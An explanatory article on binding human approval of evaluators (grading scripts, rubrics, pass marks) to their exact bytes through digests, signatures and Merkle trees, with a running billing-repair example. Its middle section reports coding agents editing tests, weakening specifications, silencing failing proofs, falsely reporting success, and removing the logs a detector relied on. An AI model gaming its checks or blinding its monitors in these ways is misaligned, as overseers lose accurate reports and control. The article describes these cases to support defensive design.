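# Binding approval of an evaluator to its exact bytes: how it works and where it fails

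## Evaluators, approvals and digests

An evaluator is anything whose verdict on other work people rely on, such as a test suite, a grading rubric, a formal specification (a precise statement of what correct work must satisfy), a proof checker, or a language model acting as a judge. Once a person has reviewed an evaluator and found it fit for use, the system binds that approval to the evaluator's exact bytes by storing it with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the evaluator's files. Before the evaluator runs again, the system recomputes the digest. If anyone has edited the files, even by one character, the two digests differ and the evaluator counts as unapproved until someone reviews it again.

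Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands, to repair bugs in its billing software. Nobody reads every repair. Three files determine whether a repair goes into the product. The first is a grading script, which runs the company's tests on the repaired program and calculates a mark from zero to ten. Part of the mark comes from a language model, which the script calls to judge the repair against a rubric, the second file. The third file contains a single character, the pass mark, 8. The script accepts any repair that scores at least that.

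Before approving these files, a reviewer checks whether the script's tests cover the cases that matter for billing, whether a failed test actually lowers the mark, and what happens if the repaired program crashes halfway (a careless script may count a crash as "no failures"). In the rubric, she looks for wording that a bad repair could satisfy. She also has to decide which faults the company can accept at a pass mark of 8, which is a judgment about risk. She may also run the evaluator on repairs that she already knows to be good or bad. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a similar system, in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. A human checks whether each specification expresses what people meant, and reviewing agents search for counterexamples, which become cases that the finished checker must reject. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) also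 leaves this duty to people, since software can check a proof but somebody still has to read the proved statement and judge whether it is the one they wanted.

The reviewer's decision goes into an approval record, which identifies her, what she approved, the use she approved it for, and the trust level, which is how far the system may rely on the evaluator without asking a human again. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents release, requires each record to contain the type of decision, the approver's role, the item's exact version and digest, and the time. It forbids reusing a record for another item or another risk unless a policy explicitly allows it. Under this rule, approving the grading script for billing repairs does not approve it for the login system.

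### Names, locations and version numbers

The hard part of recording an approval is identifying what she approved. Suppose the record contains only the name "grading script", and a week later somebody changes the script but keeps the name. The system looks up the name, finds the approval, and runs the changed script under that approval.

The code editor Cursor had this fault until July 2025. Cursor can connect its AI assistant to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A configuration entry gives each tool a name and the command that starts it, and Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that this approval covered only the name. Someone who could edit the shared configuration could change the command later, and Cursor would run the new command without asking. The researchers, from the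 security firm Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In their tests of that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval prompt. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. The evidence is a proof of concept, and the researchers mention no victims.

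Approving a file location or a web address is no safer, because a replacement file at that location inherits the approval. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, observe that MCP software trusts a tool server purely because of its web address or its path on the local machine. In one of their scenarios, which needs no break-in, the owner of a trusted server lets its domain name expire, a stranger buys the name, and every user's software keeps connecting to the address that the user once approved. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes a similar gap in ordinary software delivery. After a reviewer approves a deployment, the job fetches the code by branch name, a movable label for the latest state of a line of work, so it runs whatever the label points to by then.

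Publishers should issue a new version number whenever content changes, but they set the number themselves and nothing forces them to change it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0", which a user allows to go online and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider alters the program on its own server so that it also collects the user's financial documents, but leaves the label at v1.0. Software that compares version numbers does not detect the change, so it does not ask the user for approval again.

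Both the ETDI paper and the MCP-38 catalogue call such a change a rug pull. The ETDI paper traces it to a few ordinary design choices. The tool's code lives on a server that its provider can change at will. The user's software asks for consent once and typically does not fetch and recheck the tool's full description on later calls. If the tool's name or version number is unchanged, nothing triggers a second request for consent, and users rarely look hard at a tool they think they have already vetted. MCP also gives the user's software no way to verify that a tool is still the one the user authorised, which the MCP-38 catalogue lists as a separate threat.

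Names, locations and version numbers can't reliably identify what was approved, because they can stay the same while the content changes, and the person who changes the content often controls them too. An approval bound to a file's bytes avoids this problem, because the content can't change without the bytes changing.

### Digests and signatures

The simplest way to bind an approval to exact bytes is to keep a copy of the approved file and compare it with the current file before each use. Storing a digest instead of the copy does the same job in far less space.

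A computer stores every file as a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A cryptographic hash function computes a fixed-length output, the digest, from a byte sequence of any length. SHA-256, the widely used function that Hossen uses, always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes give the same digest on every machine. In the billing example, the pass-mark file contains only the character 8, and its SHA-256 digest begins 2c624232. Changing the 8 to a 7 produces a digest that begins 7902699b, with no visible relation to the old one. Adding an invisible line break after the 8 would also change the digest.

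There are more possible files than digests, so different files with the same digest must exist. The method depends on nobody being able to find them. For SHA-256, the best general search for any two files that share a digest takes around 2^128 attempts, far more than all existing computers could make. Finding a substitute for one particular approved file takes around 2^256 attempts.

Nobody can rebuild a file from its digest, so the record still needs a name or a path to find the file. The simplest record in Hossen's paper is a pair, B = (p, H(R[p])), where R is the project as it stood at approval, p is the path of the approved file, R[p] is that file's content, and H is the hash function. By the time the file is used, the project may have changed to a later state R′, so the checker computes H(R′[p]) and accepts the file only if the result equals the stored digest. For the billing evaluator,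 the record would hold three such pairs, one each for the script, the rubric and the pass mark.

The practice has no settled name. Hossen refers to binding a file, Shen and colleagues refer to tool pinning, and Philipp freezes certain pieces of trusted code "by hash".

A digest identifies bytes but not who approved them. Anyone can compute the digest of a doctored script and write it next to the reviewer's name. A signature can show that the reviewer approved the bytes. She has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Her software uses the private key and the bytes (in practice, usually their digest) to make a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key endorsed exactly those bytes. Forging a signature without the private key is as infeasible in practice as finding a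 different file with the same digest. Software distributors have built systems that rely on signatures.

ETDI, a design with demonstration code, uses both signatures and digests. The provider of a tool signs the tool's definition. The user's software checks the signature, then computes the definition's digest and compares it with the one it stored when the user last gave approval. If the digests differ, the software asks the user for approval again, even if the version number is the same. The signature stops an impostor who lacks the provider's key, while the stored digest catches a change by a provider who has turned dishonest and can still sign the altered definition.

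ETDI detects an alteration only if it changes the bytes covered by the digest. An ETDI definition consists of the tool's name, description, input and output format, version and permissions, and it may include a digest of the server's interface. A provider who rewrites the program behind an unchanged description and interface changes none of this, so ETDI could fail to detect the altered Daily Wallpaper, even though its designers invented that example and designed the defence for it. Shen and colleagues recommend the same remedy of storing digests of approved definitions, alerting the user when one changes, and asking for approval again. They cite ETDI for it, so their agreement is not separate evidence that it works.

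### Integrity and adequacy

The evaluator in use has integrity if it is the one that somebody approved, and adequacy if it measures what its approver meant it to measure. It can have either property without the other.

Suppose that after the approval an engineer notices that the grading script expects the wrong rounding of sales tax, and corrects it. The corrected script measures sound billing better than the approved one, but the reviewer didn't approve it, so integrity has failed even though adequacy has not. Binding approval to bytes will therefore withdraw trust from the corrected script. That seems right, though annoying, because a digest shows only that the script changed, not whether the change was a helpful correction or sabotage.

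The evaluator can give a wrong verdict even if nobody touches the files. If every invoice in the tests is in dollars and the reviewer missed this, a repair that ruins all euro invoices gets a mark of ten. All three digests match the record, yet the repair fails for half the customers. Philipp acknowledges this limit in his own system, where agents may not edit a specification after review: "A wrong specification can be frozen." He tries to catch wrong specifications by reviewing them and testing them against the behaviour of existing software, but says he cannot prove them correct.

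A matching digest shows that an evaluator is still the one the reviewer approved, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was right to approve it. A company that reviews its evaluators badly will therefore get very little from hashing them.

### Agents that work next to their own checks

Programmers have always been able to edit the tests that check their code, since the two usually sit in the same project. This matters more with coding agents, which now produce code faster than people can review it, as Philipp notes. One solution is to have machines check the code while people read only the specification. People then review the evaluator instead of the code. If the evaluator can change without anyone noticing, human review no longer covers the evaluator or the code.

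Agents also have a reason to change the evaluator. Philipp's threat model includes an agent that weakens a specification until it is trivial, edits the tests, or reports a success that no check supports. In his model, an agent can do this without malice if its training or instructions reward a passing verdict, since weakening the check is one way to get one. He cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing proof steps by adding an assumption and then reported success.

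Lowering the pass mark can make an agent seem much better to a manager who follows the pass rate. Suppose the billing agent submits 100 repairs, of which 60 get a mark of 8 or more and another 25 get a 7. With the pass mark at 8, the pass rate is 60%. If somebody, or the agent itself, changes the pass mark to 7, the rate rises to 85%, although the repairs haven't changed.

This risk is greatest in AI systems that make lasting changes both to themselves and to the procedure for making such changes. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey these systems in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They warn that when the procedure can revise the criteria for judging success, a higher score may reflect a change in what the system measures and no real gain. In one study they cite, code reviews written by a model grew more favourable while the code got worse. Another found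 that graders can become more permissive without any gain in ability. These findings come from particular experimental systems and give no rate for ordinary software projects, but they show that the problem is not just hypothetical.

Pu and colleagues' survey includes a case in which hashing the grading script would not have been enough. In an experiment with the DGM, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, a hidden detector used log entries to find a certain fault in the agent's use of tools. One version of the agent removed the logging and left the fault in place. A digest of the detector's file would have matched before and after this change. Pu and colleagues point out that protecting the scorer alone does not protect the channels through which it observes the work. They recommend that the evidence for accepting a change should bind the candidate, its inputs and outputs, the evaluator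 and the decision together.

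## The rule that withdraws trust after any edit, and what it guarantees

The system can reduce the billing evaluator's three files to one digest. It lists each file's name and digest in a fixed order, then hashes the list. An edit to any file changes that file's digest, and therefore the digest of the list. D1 is the digest of the approved evaluator.

The approval record stores D1 with everything else the system needs to decide whether the approval applies. A full record might look like this:

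| Field | Billing example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Billing grader | Helps people find the record; the check ignores it |
| Hash function | SHA-256 | The checker must use the same function |
| Digest | D1 | Identifies the approved bytes |
| Reviewer | Her name and role | Shows who decided, and whether she had the authority |
| Use | Repairs to billing software | Stops anyone reusing the approval for other work |
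| Trust level | Automatic | Sets how far the system may rely on the verdict |
| Dates | Approved 1 March, expires 1 September | Forces a fresh review eventually |
| Status | Not revoked | Lets someone withdraw the approval without editing the evaluator |
| Evidence | Digest of her notes and trial runs | Shows later what she examined |
| Signature | Made with her private key | Shows that she approved this exact record |

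The record has a use field because an approval covers less than people tend to assume. *SoK* (2026), a study of failures in product evaluation, describes this limit in the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories examine product security. A certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, and a product can be certified even if nobody examined its most-used features. In an approval record, the digest identifies the version, but the reviewer has to state the intended use.

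*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a design for controlling the changes that AI agents make to computing infrastructure. The design ties each approval to a digest of the evidence behind it, so nobody can detach the approval and use it elsewhere. An approval expires when a set period ends or when the evidence becomes too old.

### The lookup rule

The billing company uses three trust levels. At the untrusted level, the grader's marks have no effect and a person reads every repair. At the advisory level, a person sees the mark but still makes the decision. At the automatic level, any repair that reaches the pass mark goes into the product without human review.

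To find the level of an evaluator x for a use u, the system computes the digest H(x) and searches the approval records. A record is valid if a reviewer with the right authority made it, it has not expired, and nobody has revoked it. The rule is then:

level(x, u) = the level in a valid record for use u whose digest equals H(x)

level(x, u) = untrusted, if there is no such record

The result depends only on the current bytes, the use and the records, not on the evaluator's name, when it was last edited or who edited it. The rule treats an evaluator that was approved last year and edited this morning the same as one that was never reviewed, because neither has a matching record.

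Two valid records can match the same bytes but give different levels, for instance because two reviewers disagreed. The rule as written doesn't specify which level to use in that case, and the cautious choice is the lower one.

### From approval to refusal

On Monday the reviewer approves the evaluator with its pass mark of 8. Her software computes D1, fills in the record, signs it and stores it.

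On Tuesday the coding agent submits a repair. Before the evaluator runs, a small program called the checker loads the three files into memory and recomputes their digest. It gets D1 and finds the record. It verifies the record's signature, use, dates and status, then starts the evaluator at the automatic level. The repair scores 9 and goes into the product.

That night somebody changes the pass mark from 8 to 7. On Wednesday the agent submits another repair, and the checker loads the files again. The pass-mark file now has a different digest, which changes its line in the list and makes the digest of the whole list D2. No record contains D2, so the evaluator drops to the untrusted level. The checker refuses to run it, and the repair waits for a person to read it. The outcome would be the same if the agent, a helpful engineer or a failing disk had changed the file.

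The checker must run the same copy of the files that it hashed. If it hashes the files on disk and then loads them again to run them, somebody could change them between the two reads.

The check should also fail closed, meaning it refuses whenever it can't finish. A missing file, an unreadable record and a record store that doesn't respond should all lead to refusal. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, built a checker on this principle for the programming language Scratch. An untrusted optimiser proposes a simpler version of a Scratch program and supplies a certificate with the digests of the old and new versions. The checker first recomputes both digests and rejects the proposal if either is wrong. It also rejects the proposal if one of its later checks crashes.

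Failing closed handles checks that can't finish, but it doesn't help when a check finishes with the wrong answer. An independent audit found that Si and Zhang's checker had accepted eight unsafe rewrites because the tests for each type of rewrite missed ways a player could notice the change. After the researchers fixed all eight, the checker wrongly accepted none of 4,278 deliberately altered rewrites. Comparing digests is much simpler than judging a rewrite, so it leaves less room for such mistakes.

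### What the rule does without being told

If a system stores "approved: yes" beside the evaluator's name, somebody has to notice an edit and change the entry to "no". The person who made the edit may not realise that it matters, or may not want anyone to look. Under the lookup rule, demotion (the fall to the untrusted level) happens without anyone having to send a message, because the edited bytes no longer match the record for D1, which stays unchanged. A machine that has been offline for a week can still detect the edit if it has a copy of the records.

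Demotion takes effect at the next check. If somebody edits the files during a grading run, the run continues with the copy already in memory. This does no harm because that copy is the approved one.

The rule also depends only on the evaluator's current bytes. If the engineer changes the 7 back to an 8, the digest is D1 again and the evaluator regains the automatic level without another review. This is convenient after an accidental edit, and reasonable because the reviewer approved exactly these bytes. But an old approved version also regains trust if someone restores it, even if the company replaced it because of a fault. Software distributors have had to deal with the same problem.

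The rule withdraws trust at the next check after any edit, even a spelling correction, but discovering a defect does not trigger it. Suppose an engineer notices that the tests contain no euro invoices. The digest is still D1 and the record is still valid, so the grader will go on accepting repairs automatically until somebody revokes the record.

This is why the record needs an expiry date and a status that people can change. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* includes a controller that watches for signs of trouble and can suspend approvals for a type of action, a service or a region. The system checks for suspensions when it admits a request and again when it carries the request out. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for proving properties of software without publishing it, covers faults in the platform that performed the audit. Once the platform's maker revokes the faulty version, certificates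 issued under it fail verification, and somebody must rerun the audit on the repaired platform to get new ones.

### Recording which evaluator gave each verdict

If the company revokes D1 because of the missing euro tests, it needs to know which repairs went into the product based on D1's verdicts. It can find out only if each verdict includes the digest of the evaluator that produced it. A useful verdict record contains the digest of the repair, the digest of the evaluator, the mark, the decision and the time. The certificates in *Attestable Audit* include the first of these, since they tie an audit's verdicts to the digest of the software that the auditor examined.

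The digests also help managers who follow the pass rate. If the rate jumps after somebody lowers the pass mark, they can see that the later verdicts came from D2, so they should not credit the agent with the whole improvement.

A complete verdict record still leaves one way to cheat. Suppose a repair scores 7 and somebody wants to accept it. They persuade the reviewer to approve a pass mark of 7, which creates a valid record for D2, and then grade the repair again. Every check succeeds because the verdict contains D2 and the reviewer approved D2, even though somebody chose the standard after seeing the result. To prevent this, the company has to fix the evaluator's digest before the agent submits its work.

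*ERC-8412*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a way to do this when one party pays an AI agent for work. Before any work exists, the payer registers a digest of the acceptance criteria and a list of obligations, each marked as required or waivable. When the work arrives, a verifier records each obligation as met, waived, unmet or not applicable. A program on the blockchain rejects any verdict of "satisfied" if a required obligation is unmet. For the billing company, one obligation might be that every invoice test passes, and another that tax totals stay the same. Because the obligations are listed separately, a critic can dispute a specific one instead of a single overall score.

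The draft compares this with medical trials. Researchers could once choose which result to report after seeing the data, a practice called outcome switching. In July 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication. A project at Oxford later compared trials in five major journals with their registered plans and found that switching was still widespread. The registry stored each plan, but volunteers had to compare it with the published paper by hand. This suggests that registering D1 in advance is not enough for the billing company. The system must also compare the digest in each verdict with the registered one and refuse the verdict if they differ.

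*ERC-8412* uses a blockchain only to prove the order of events. Anyone who controls an ordinary record can backdate it, and a payer, an agent and a verifier from different organisations may have no record keeper that they all trust. Departments of one company usually have one, so an internal log could prove the order instead, provided the agent and its supporters can't alter it.

Replies to the draft clarified what it adds. One participant already publishes a digest of the grading rubric with each verdict. Because the digest is published after the judgment, it shows which rubric applied but not that the rubric existed before the work. Another participant pointed out, and the author agreed, that registering a digest in advance is an established technique, whatever the digest covers, and that the itemised obligations are the new part.

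Readers also found that the draft's rules allowed both a verdict and an "expired" result at the exact moment of expiry, so one could overwrite the other. The author corrected this. A later comment described a combination of outcomes for which the rules allowed no verdict. *ERC-8412* is best read as a clear statement of the problem with an unfinished solution.

### Skills with verification levels

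Two published designs use most of the parts described so far, although neither certifies evaluators. One, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), covers skills, the packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that an AI agent loads to perform a task. A skill can cause the agent to delete files or send payments. The safest policy is to ask a person before every irreversible action, but Metere argues that people who face constant requests stop reading them and approve everything. He wants the system to ask less often about verified skills.

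Each skill carries a signed description, its manifest, which lists what the skill may do and gives its verification level. There are four levels:

- UNVERIFIED is the default. The system asks a person before every irreversible action.
- DECLARED means that a trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that it does only what its manifest lists. The system stops asking about the listed actions.
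- TESTED means that the skill has also passed trials with agents that try to cause damage. After each trial, the log of approved actions had to match the changes that actually occurred. The system repeats this comparison during use and ends the session if it fails.
- FORMAL requires a machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its list. Metere calls this level aspirational for now.

He prefers fixed levels to a numerical trust score because an agent might argue its way up a continuous scale a little at a time. People can also audit and revoke a fixed level more easily. Only the operator, or a process the operator has authorised, can set the level, and the running system never raises it.

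The system loads a skill in seven steps:

1. It reads the manifest and rejects unknown or missing fields.
2. It looks up the signer in a list of trusted signers.
3. It checks the signature, which covers both the manifest and the skill's content.
4. It checks that the signer may sign skills with this security classification.
5. It checks that the person running the agent has clearance for that classification.
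6. It checks that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
7. It registers the listed actions, with the verification level, in the component that controls what the agent does.

If any step fails, loading stops and the system records the failure in the audit log. These steps all run before the agent reads any outside input, and the set of loaded skills then stays fixed for the session. If the agent tries to edit a skill, the system asks a person to approve the change and logs the digests from before and after the attempt. An approved edit produces a new skill, which needs verification before the next session.

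Step 6 would improve the billing company's system by making a record valid only if the reviewer had the authority to grant the level it contains. A junior engineer, for example, might be able to approve the grader as advisory but not as automatic. The ban on raising levels while the system runs also applies here, because an agent should never be able to raise the level of the grader that judges its work.

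Metere writes that the TESTED level applies to the manifest digest that was tested, and that editing the skill's content cancels it. But none of the five required manifest fields is a digest of the content, so editing only the content would leave the manifest digest unchanged. The signature in step 3 does detect the edit, because it also covers the content. A company that copied the scheme for evaluators and stored only a manifest digest would lose that protection, unless its manifest included digests of the evaluator's files.

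Metere's design also differs from the plain lookup rule in how it treats old versions. Each manifest has a version number that can only increase, and the system rejects any manifest older than one it has already seen for the same skill, so restoring a skill's old bytes does not restore trust in it.

Metere used 27,000 simulated runs to test the comparison between the log and the actual changes. The comparison raised no false alarms and caught every fault he inserted, including actions outside the log and actions on the wrong target. The runs did not test whether a skill loses its level after an edit, which is the part that matters most for evaluators.

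### Certificates for programs that can't act directly

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) presents a way to certify executors, the programs that plan individual steps in an AI workflow. An executor should only describe an action, such as sending a web request. A separate component checks the description and performs the action. McCann calls an executor pure if it cannot act directly. He compiles executors to WebAssembly, a program format in which code can call outside functions only if it declares them in a list of imports. A certifier can therefore establish purity by checking that every import is on a whitelist of harmless functions.

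The certificate has four parts: the digest of the executor, the digest of the purity proof (the list of imports and how the certifier classified each one), a signature over those two digests, and metadata such as the certifier's identity, the time and the version of the whitelist. Before an executor runs, a gate checks the signature and compares the digests of the executor and the proof with those in the certificate. It then rereads the executor's imports, compares them with the current whitelist, and confirms that the proof's conclusion is "pure".

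The gate's first three checks would work for an evaluator almost unchanged, but the others would not. The gate can recompute purity mechanically from a list of imports, but no program can recompute whether the billing rubric rewards good repairs. If a certificate for an executor were wrong, the later checks might still catch the error, whereas an approval record for an evaluator rests only on the reviewer's judgment.

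The signature McCann defines covers the two digests but not the metadata. This does limited damage in his system, since the gate compares the imports with the current whitelist anyway. An approval record, however, lists the use and the trust level beside the digest. If the reviewer's signature left them out, somebody could change "advisory" to "automatic" without invalidating it, so her signature should cover the whole record.

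In McCann's system, if a function whitelisted as harmless turns out to be dangerous, the operator removes it from the whitelist, and every certificate that relied on it fails at the gate. The system has no separate list of revoked certificates. The billing company could adapt this by including the version of its review guidelines in each record. If it found that version 3 never mentioned foreign currencies, it could reject every approval made under that version at once, without first working out which evaluators had the fault.

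McCann also adds the certificate's digest to the record of each workflow step, so an auditor can later see which certificate applied. This serves the same purpose as putting the evaluator's digest in each verdict.

The check takes almost no time. McCann reports 39 to 42 microseconds per executor in his abstract, but his results give medians of 49 and 53 microseconds for the two production executors he timed. The figures disagree, but all are far below a millisecond. He measured small programs of up to 133 kilobytes, and hashing takes longer for larger files. For an evaluator of this size, most of the effort goes into human review.

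### The guarantee and its proof

The rule guarantees that if the system accepts an evaluator that no reviewer approved, then the hash function, the record or the comparison has failed.

To prove this, assume that the system accepted y and that the comparison worked. Then the checker hashed the bytes that it went on to run and found an apparently valid record whose digest equals H(y). If no authorised reviewer made that record, or if someone had revoked it, the record has failed. Otherwise, a reviewer made it when she approved some evaluator x, so its digest is H(x). Nobody approved y, so x and y are different evaluators, yet H(x) = H(y), so the hash function has failed.

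In the billing example, y is the evaluator with the pass mark of 7. The system would accept it on Wednesday only if D2 equaled D1, the store contained a record for D2 that no reviewer made, or the checker ran the files despite finding no match.

McCann proves a similar theorem for his certificates. A certificate for one executor can't be used for a modified one unless someone finds two executors with the same digest or forges a signature. He wrote the proof by hand and did not check it with software, but it is short enough for a reader to verify.

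The proof treats x and y as single byte sequences, although the billing evaluator has three files. *Matoi* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent can reuse earlier safety evidence, makes this assumption explicit. The proof depends on whether two states are equal. Comparing digests can substitute for comparing the states only if the encoding is faithful, meaning that different states always produce different bytes, and nobody can find a relevant collision.

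Even with a perfect hash function, the check can fail if the encoding turns different files into the same bytes. Suppose the company had joined the rubric and the pass mark into one sequence before hashing. If the rubric ends with "out of 10" and the pass mark is 8, the joined text ends with "out of 108". Moving the 8 into the rubric and leaving the pass-mark file empty gives the same text. A badly written script might read the empty file as zero and accept everything. The list of separate file names and digests avoids this, because the two versions of the pass-mark file have different digests.

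The guarantee also depends on who can write to the record store, since anyone who can add a valid record can make the system accept anything. It covers only the bytes that went into the digest, so a change to anything else, such as a library the grading script uses, can alter the verdict without changing D1.

The rule limits which evaluators the system accepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will accept an approved one. If somebody deletes the record for D1, the grader stops working and repairs pile up for human review. The company loses time, but the deletion doesn't let a bad repair through.

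### When the author of the evaluator is hostile

The hash function can fail in two ways, depending on whether an attacker chooses one of the files or both. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can find a different file with the same digest as a given file. Collision resistance means that nobody can find any two different files with the same digest.

Suppose an honest engineer wrote the grading script and a reviewer approved it. To replace the script without losing that approval, an attacker must find a different file with the same digest. With SHA-256, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^256, so the search takes about 2^256 attempts. If the store holds a million approved evaluators, matching any one of them still takes about 2^236 attempts.

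A hostile author has an easier task because he can prepare two scripts with the same digest, one sound and one that accepts bad repairs, before he submits anything. He gives the sound script to the reviewer, who approves it. Later he substitutes the other script, and the checker finds that its digest matches the approved one. Only the hash function's collision resistance prevents this attack, since it requires no mistake by the reviewer and no change to the record.

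Finding a collision takes less work than finding a second preimage because the attacker has no fixed target. If he creates q scripts, they form about q²/2 pairs, and each pair's hashes match with a probability of 1 in 2^256, so the expected number of matches is about q²/2^257. This becomes substantial only when q is near 2^128, so a general search for a collision in SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts, the square root of the work for a second preimage. At a billion billion attempts per second, the search would still take about ten trillion years.

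By the same formula, if a company hashed 2^40 files (about a trillion), the probability that any two would share a digest would be about 2^80/2^257 = 2^-177. Accidental collisions are therefore no concern, since a faulty disk or a mistake in the checker is far more likely.

A hostile author is a realistic possibility when AI agents write the evaluators, as they do in Philipp's system. McCann likewise assumes that an executor's author may be hostile. A company that makes this assumption needs a hash function for which nobody can find any collisions, not just one that protects existing files.

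### How SHA-1 lost its collision resistance

A hash function can lose its collision resistance, as happened with the older function SHA-1. Its digests have 160 bits, so a general search for a collision should take about 2^80 attempts. Researchers described a faster attack in 2004, but for years nobody had the computing power to carry it out. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, produced two different files with the same digest. Their attack took work equivalent to about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, or roughly 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. This was more than 100,000 times faster than a general search. According to *Understanding and Securing TLS*, a set of university seminar notes, the researchers estimated the cost at $110,000 on rented cloud computers.

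A collision of this kind has limited use because the attacker has little control over how the two files differ. A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous because the attacker can pick any two different beginnings, then compute endings that give the complete files the same digest.

Leurent and Peyrin carried out the first such attack on SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, published in 2020. It ran for two months on 900 graphics processors, which cost $75,000 to rent. They estimated that the same attack would cost $45,000 at lower rental prices and without the time they lost in preparing it, and that an ordinary collision would cost $11,000. Both attacks were within reach of a small criminal group. The $11,000 estimate was a tenth of the one from 2017, but the two aren't directly comparable because the drop came from both better methods and the use of cheap gaming hardware.

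Leurent and Peyrin's demonstration closely resembles the case of the hostile evaluator author. In PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages, people vouch for each other's identity by signing each other's keys. The researchers made two keys with different identities whose certificates had the same SHA-1 digest. If someone signed the key with the attacker's name, the signature was equally valid for the key with the victim's name, which the signer had not examined.

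The attack leaves blocks of meaningless data in both files, which limits its use against evaluators. Leurent and Peyrin used features of the PGP and picture formats to accommodate these blocks. A one-character pass-mark file has no room for them, and a careful reviewer would probably question them in a short grading script, but she would be much less likely to notice them in an image, a compiled program or the stored numbers of a language model. No one has published a practical way to find a second file that matches the SHA-1 digest of a given file that wasn't crafted for the attack. Old SHA-1 approvals of evaluators from trustworthy authors are therefore weaker than they should be, but they did not all become worthless in 2017.

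People were slow to stop using SHA-1. NIST, the American standards agency, deprecated it in 2011 and banned it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. When Leurent and Peyrin reported their attack, the older branch of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, still relied on SHA-1 by default when users certified each other's keys. They also noted that Git, the version-control system most programmers use, was built on SHA-1. An approval that identifies an evaluator by its Git commit may therefore depend on SHA-1, even if nobody at the company chose it.

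Nobody has published a comparable attack on SHA-256. If someone did, the company would need new records with digests from a stronger function. It could create them without repeating its reviews if it had saved copies of the files when they were approved. If it had kept only the digests, it could no longer be sure that the files now on its machines were the ones the reviewer had read, and she would have to read them again.

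## Deciding which bytes make up the evaluator

D1 covers three files: the grading script, the rubric and the pass mark. A repair's mark depends on much more than these files.

Suppose the script loads a library that compares amounts of money. A new version of the library treats amounts within a cent of each other as equal, and the company's machines install it overnight. The next morning the script passes a repair that gets the tax wrong by a cent on every invoice. The script itself has not changed, so the digest is still D1 and the evaluator keeps its automatic level.

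A setting can have the same effect. Many programming languages let users speed up programs by switching off assertions, the statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong. If someone switches them off on the grading machine, a test built from assertions finishes without reporting a failure. The script also reads sample invoices from a separate folder, and deleting the hardest ones would raise most marks. The runtime, the program that executes the script, can also affect the results. Python 2 rounds 2.5 to 3, but Python 3 rounds it to 2, so a script that rounds tax to whole cents may expect different amounts under the two versions.

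An evaluator's dependency set is everything outside its main file that could be changed in a way that alters its verdict on at least one piece of work. This can include libraries, settings, data, the runtime, and any model the evaluator calls. The rubric and the pass mark are therefore part of the grading script's dependency set, and D1 covers both.

The company wants the digest to cover the main file and its dependency set, and nothing else. If the digest omits one of these items, somebody can change that item, and verdicts can change without any demotion. If the digest includes an item outside this set, a change to that item removes the evaluator's approval unnecessarily. The company can't determine the full dependency set just by reading the script. It could record every file that the script opens during a trial run, which would find the library and the invoices but miss anything that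 the trial didn't need. For example, if the script opens a currency table only for euro invoices and the trial had none, the table won't be in the record.

The full list can be long. Philipp publishes such a list, which he calls a trust manifest, for his proof checkers. It includes compilers, standard libraries, the programs that read input files, and the code that prints the verdict. A human reviews about 5,100 lines of specifications. AI agents wrote the input-reading programs, the printing code and the tools that enforce the rules, which add nearly 10,000 lines. That count excludes the compilers.

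Sometimes the evaluator depends on the work it checks. Suppose the tests call the billing program's own rounding function to calculate the expected tax. An agent that repairs this function also changes the expected answers, so the tests compare the function with itself. Including the function in the evaluator's hash doesn't solve this, because every repair would then demote the evaluator. The tests need their own copy of the function, which the agent can't edit.

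### One digest for many files

The list of files and digests behind D1 is a manifest. The company can add the invoices, the libraries and the runtime to the manifest and still store only one digest. The tools of the programming language Go (2018) likewise hash every file in a package of code and record one digest for the package, so that a programmer who downloads it later can check that it has the expected content.

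The checker must also guard against files that are not in the manifest. Some test programs load any settings file they find in their folder, so a new file could change the verdict even though every listed file still matched. The checker can prevent this by copying only the listed files into an empty folder and running the script there.

A Merkle tree is another way to combine many digests into one. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. Here is a tree for the three original files and a file of sample invoices:

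| Digest | Computed from | If the pass mark changes |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Grading script | Stays the same |
| h2 | Rubric | Stays the same |
| h3 | Pass mark | Changes |
| h4 | Sample invoices | Stays the same |
| h12 | h1 and h2 | Stays the same |
| h34 | h3 and h4 | Changes |
| Root | h12 and h34 | Changes |

The approval record needs only the root. If the root no longer matches, an engineer with a copy of the old tree can find the edit by comparing the two trees from the top down. The two versions of h12 match, so the script and the rubric are unchanged. The versions of h34 differ, and below them only h3 differs, so somebody changed the pass mark.

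The tree also lets someone check one file without having the others. Given the pass-mark file, h4 and h12, anyone can compute h3, then h34, then the root, and compare it with the approved root. With a million sample invoices, the check takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes, because each level halves the number of digests. A flat manifest would require all million digests, about 32 megabytes.

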